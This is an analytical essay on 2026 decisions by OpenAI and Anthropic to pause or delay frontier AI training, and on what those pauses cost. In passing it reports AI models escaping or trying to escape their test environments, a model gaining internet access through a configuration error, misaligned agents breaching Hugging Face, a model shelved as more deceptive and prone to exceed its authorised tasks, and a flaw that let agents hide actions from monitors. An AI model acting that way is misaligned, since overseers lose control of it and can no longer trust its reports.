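OpenAI also released some of its models to selected partners first. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for that, because OpenAI had already released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, later his co-founder at Anthropic, made the public case for holding it back. Rivals can also copy a restricted release without interrupting their own research.

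### OpenAI's August slowdown

On 7 August, OpenAI suspended some work on its unreleased Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model over security. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and the Hugging Face breach as signs of growing risk and announced the two-week halt in reinforcement learning.

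Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, besides pausing a major training run, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code and checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. Greg Brockman, its president, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

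Rivals responded differently from one another. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration, but Meta may have planned to speed up anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a tool that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic had found break-ins by its own models, so it had reason to take these steps whatever OpenAI did.

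OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, about a month after it suspended work on the model. The August measures therefore delayed Astra by a few weeks at most, though they may have delayed later models by more.

### The exchange of 12 September

In one week in early September, several leaders called for slower AI development. Pachocki wrote that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

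In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

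Amodei's one unilateral commitment was to embedded evaluators, outside experts who have ongoing access like employees do. He wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. If labs later agree to slow down, these evaluators could tell each lab whether the others are slowing down too.

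According to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed ninety minutes after Musk, and Hassabis called the essay's direction correct that evening. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman also supported giving independent evaluators access. Two days later he disclosed that OpenAI now writes an explicit argument for safety before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Free Press Journal reports that he hoped other labs would build on this.

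This was the fastest response to any restraint of the year, but Amodei had asked for little that day. A team of evaluators uses almost none of a lab's computing power and need not delay a model, though it might find something embarrassing. During a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

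By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry.

### How governments reacted

The call to slow down had a mixed reception in Washington. President Trump was sceptical, while some members of Congress, 51 days before the midterm elections, begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, shared the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, but he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry shaping rules for its own benefit) or an election-season trick.

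Berkowitz found no similar change of attitude in China. Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do. He writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks an agreement with China. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman asked countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. He said that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

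### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models about a week after the exchange. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

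On 28 September, during the halt, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so OpenAI's new top model arrived two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

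Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in early November. But OpenAI was correcting faults in its own model and network, and rivals without those faults had little reason to stop too. OpenAI was more like a car maker recalling one model than a lab asking the industry to slow down. The episode is evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay when its tests go badly, but it is weak evidence about whether one lab's restraint leads others to hold back.

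### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January was different because no incident forced it. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic also moved staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment and security work. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, and more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were now following them, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The teams they left make models more capable and keep them running, so losing some of their leaders may slow Anthropic down for longer than the six weeks.

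According to Mathur, the company had used the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters that made its most sensitive models harder to steal, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur says it was also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, improving the data and training environments that shape a model's behaviour, and checking, before adopting new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

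*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports two further restrictions from the same essay. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing. An internal limit is unusual among the year's examples because it stops the lab from getting the full benefit of a model it has already paid to train.

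Amodei expects that the smaller-scale research, which continued, will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If it made up a third, for instance, the six-week delay would shrink to four weeks.

Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase about half the lead of a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival, and would put a lab that was level with its rival six weeks behind. The same delay matters less against Chinese labs. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

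These estimates also limit his wider plan, which is to gain an extra year or two for safety work. If the whole American industry slowed down by that much and China did not, the American lead would be gone after 6 to 12 months. By his figures, democracies can therefore gain at most one year unless China slows down too or export controls widen the gap.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during the model's first 14 days, though safety and security work may start immediately. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Each new model speeds up work on the next, and the wait interrupts this cycle.

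The direct loss from the 14-day wait is probably small, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 30% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 10.8 days with the new one, so they lose a little over three days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven. The loss therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when the rule would be most useful.

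Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. With a 30% speed-up, that would set each lab back 14 to 21 days per model. Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter as long as it would if every lab had to wait. This ratio is an unusually exact measure of how much a lab's restraint depends on its rivals, though Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

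### OpenAI's reply and the call for a law

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement proposing that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and relax these limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each limit. Altman and Brockman did not match Anthropic's delay, but they wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Amodei had similarly promised that morning that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

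OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and a better model has a lower score. Pachocki acknowledges that labs calculate it differently, so they would have to agree on a test before they could share a limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

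In its statement, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also promised to keep publishing its perplexity scores even though they are commercially sensitive. The scores give rivals some of the information about OpenAI that it says it lacks about them.

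Amodei wants Congress to settle the matter, because he thinks only a law can make every company comply. The law he outlines would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
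- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- The law would slow the frontier itself, either by capping the computing power that companies devote to capabilities or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the thresholds, which an agency would set.

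Such a law would remove most of the disadvantage an American lab faces against domestic rivals when it holds back first, but it would not bind Chinese labs. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, it names an enforcer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

Amodei faced the charge of regulatory capture here too. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Semafor reported, according to UA.News, that one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised revisions covering whether federal rules would override state laws. By late November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from stricter rules would be unlikely to ask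 for that. The economist Alex Tabarrok says that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public, and voters distrust the industry.

### Why the cost is hard to measure

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the day Anthropic had been due to start pretraining. Google must have been preparing that model for months, and Anthropic did not announce the start date of its delay until twelve days after the release, so the release is not evidence that Google pulled ahead because Anthropic waited. Any advantage Google gained from the delay would appear only when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

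Customers' choices over a few weeks are also weak evidence. A business choosing a model in December compares those already on sale, and Anthropic's delay changed none of them. If Anthropic's share of usage fell that month, the new models from Google and OpenAI would be a likelier explanation than the delay. The effect on OpenAI of not having GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI may have lost some customers to Anthropic in October, but it was also turning customers away because it lacked computing power. Demand for the earlier Astra model had already been so heavy that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

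Anthropic's share price reveals little about the delay, although it seems more promising as evidence because investors should care about future models. The company listed its shares on 19 November in a record offering that raised $81 billion. On the day Amodei announced the delay, they closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to Ortutay, although some coverage put the rise at only about 7%. Index funds bought shares that day, investors had already read about a delay in the prospectus, and the price of a company that has been public for eleven days can move for many reasons. Some investors may also have thought that the law Amodei was proposing would suit Anthropic.

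The companies know most about their own losses, but they have reasons to exaggerate them. In a statement arguing that all labs should accept common rules, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Brockman's figure of a quarter of production engineering projects is more specific, but it does not show how long those projects stopped or what they would have earned.

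OpenAI may have borne another, more visible cost. Altman told Fortune in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Two months later, Anthropic raised its $81 billion. If safety was the main reason, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a similar amount at the same time. But OpenAI may also have had other reasons to wait, and it can still go public later.

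Isolating the effect of a pause requires knowing how fast the lab would have progressed without it. An evaluator with access to internal data could compare the lab's progress before, during and after the pause, and with that of a similar lab that did not pause. METR has already used such data to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI's perplexity scores would help measure the effect of a delay in pretraining, but would be much less useful for a pause in reinforcement learning, because that training does not aim to make a model better at predicting text.

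### Whether the pauses were publicity or convenience

Sceptics can cite a good deal of evidence. Siddiqui links Altman's talk of a voluntary pause to OpenAI's shortage of computing power, since a company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by training more slowly. OpenAI's halts in August and September both followed security failures that it had to fix anyway. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its share offering, when it no longer risked scaring off buyers of the new shares. The Washington Post noted in the autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

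The shortage of computing power does not explain the timing well. OpenAI halted training in August, before Astra was released, and the shortage that Siddiqui describes came from customers using Astra. The shortage could explain some of the September pause, but a company that mainly wanted to free up chips would have had little reason to resume after 11 days. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to explain as convenience, because OpenAI had already paid to train it and the report that a model was too deceptive to sell was not good publicity.

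Anthropic's delay is more open to doubt, because outsiders cannot check the original start date. But the prospectus had disclosed a delay to buyers of the shares, and moving more than 100 engineers away from capabilities is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. Embedded evaluators should be able to report whether those engineers stay in their new jobs, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

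A lab can be sincere about a pause that is also convenient. If it needs weeks to repair its security, it will probably slow down then and tell the public. For a rival deciding whether to follow, the lab's motives matter less than whether it would hold back when doing so was inconvenient. By Sacks's test, both companies did slow down without waiting for the government, though only for weeks. Anthropic may face a harder test in January if its security still falls short and a rival has just released a better model. It would then have to choose between extending the delay and starting to train.
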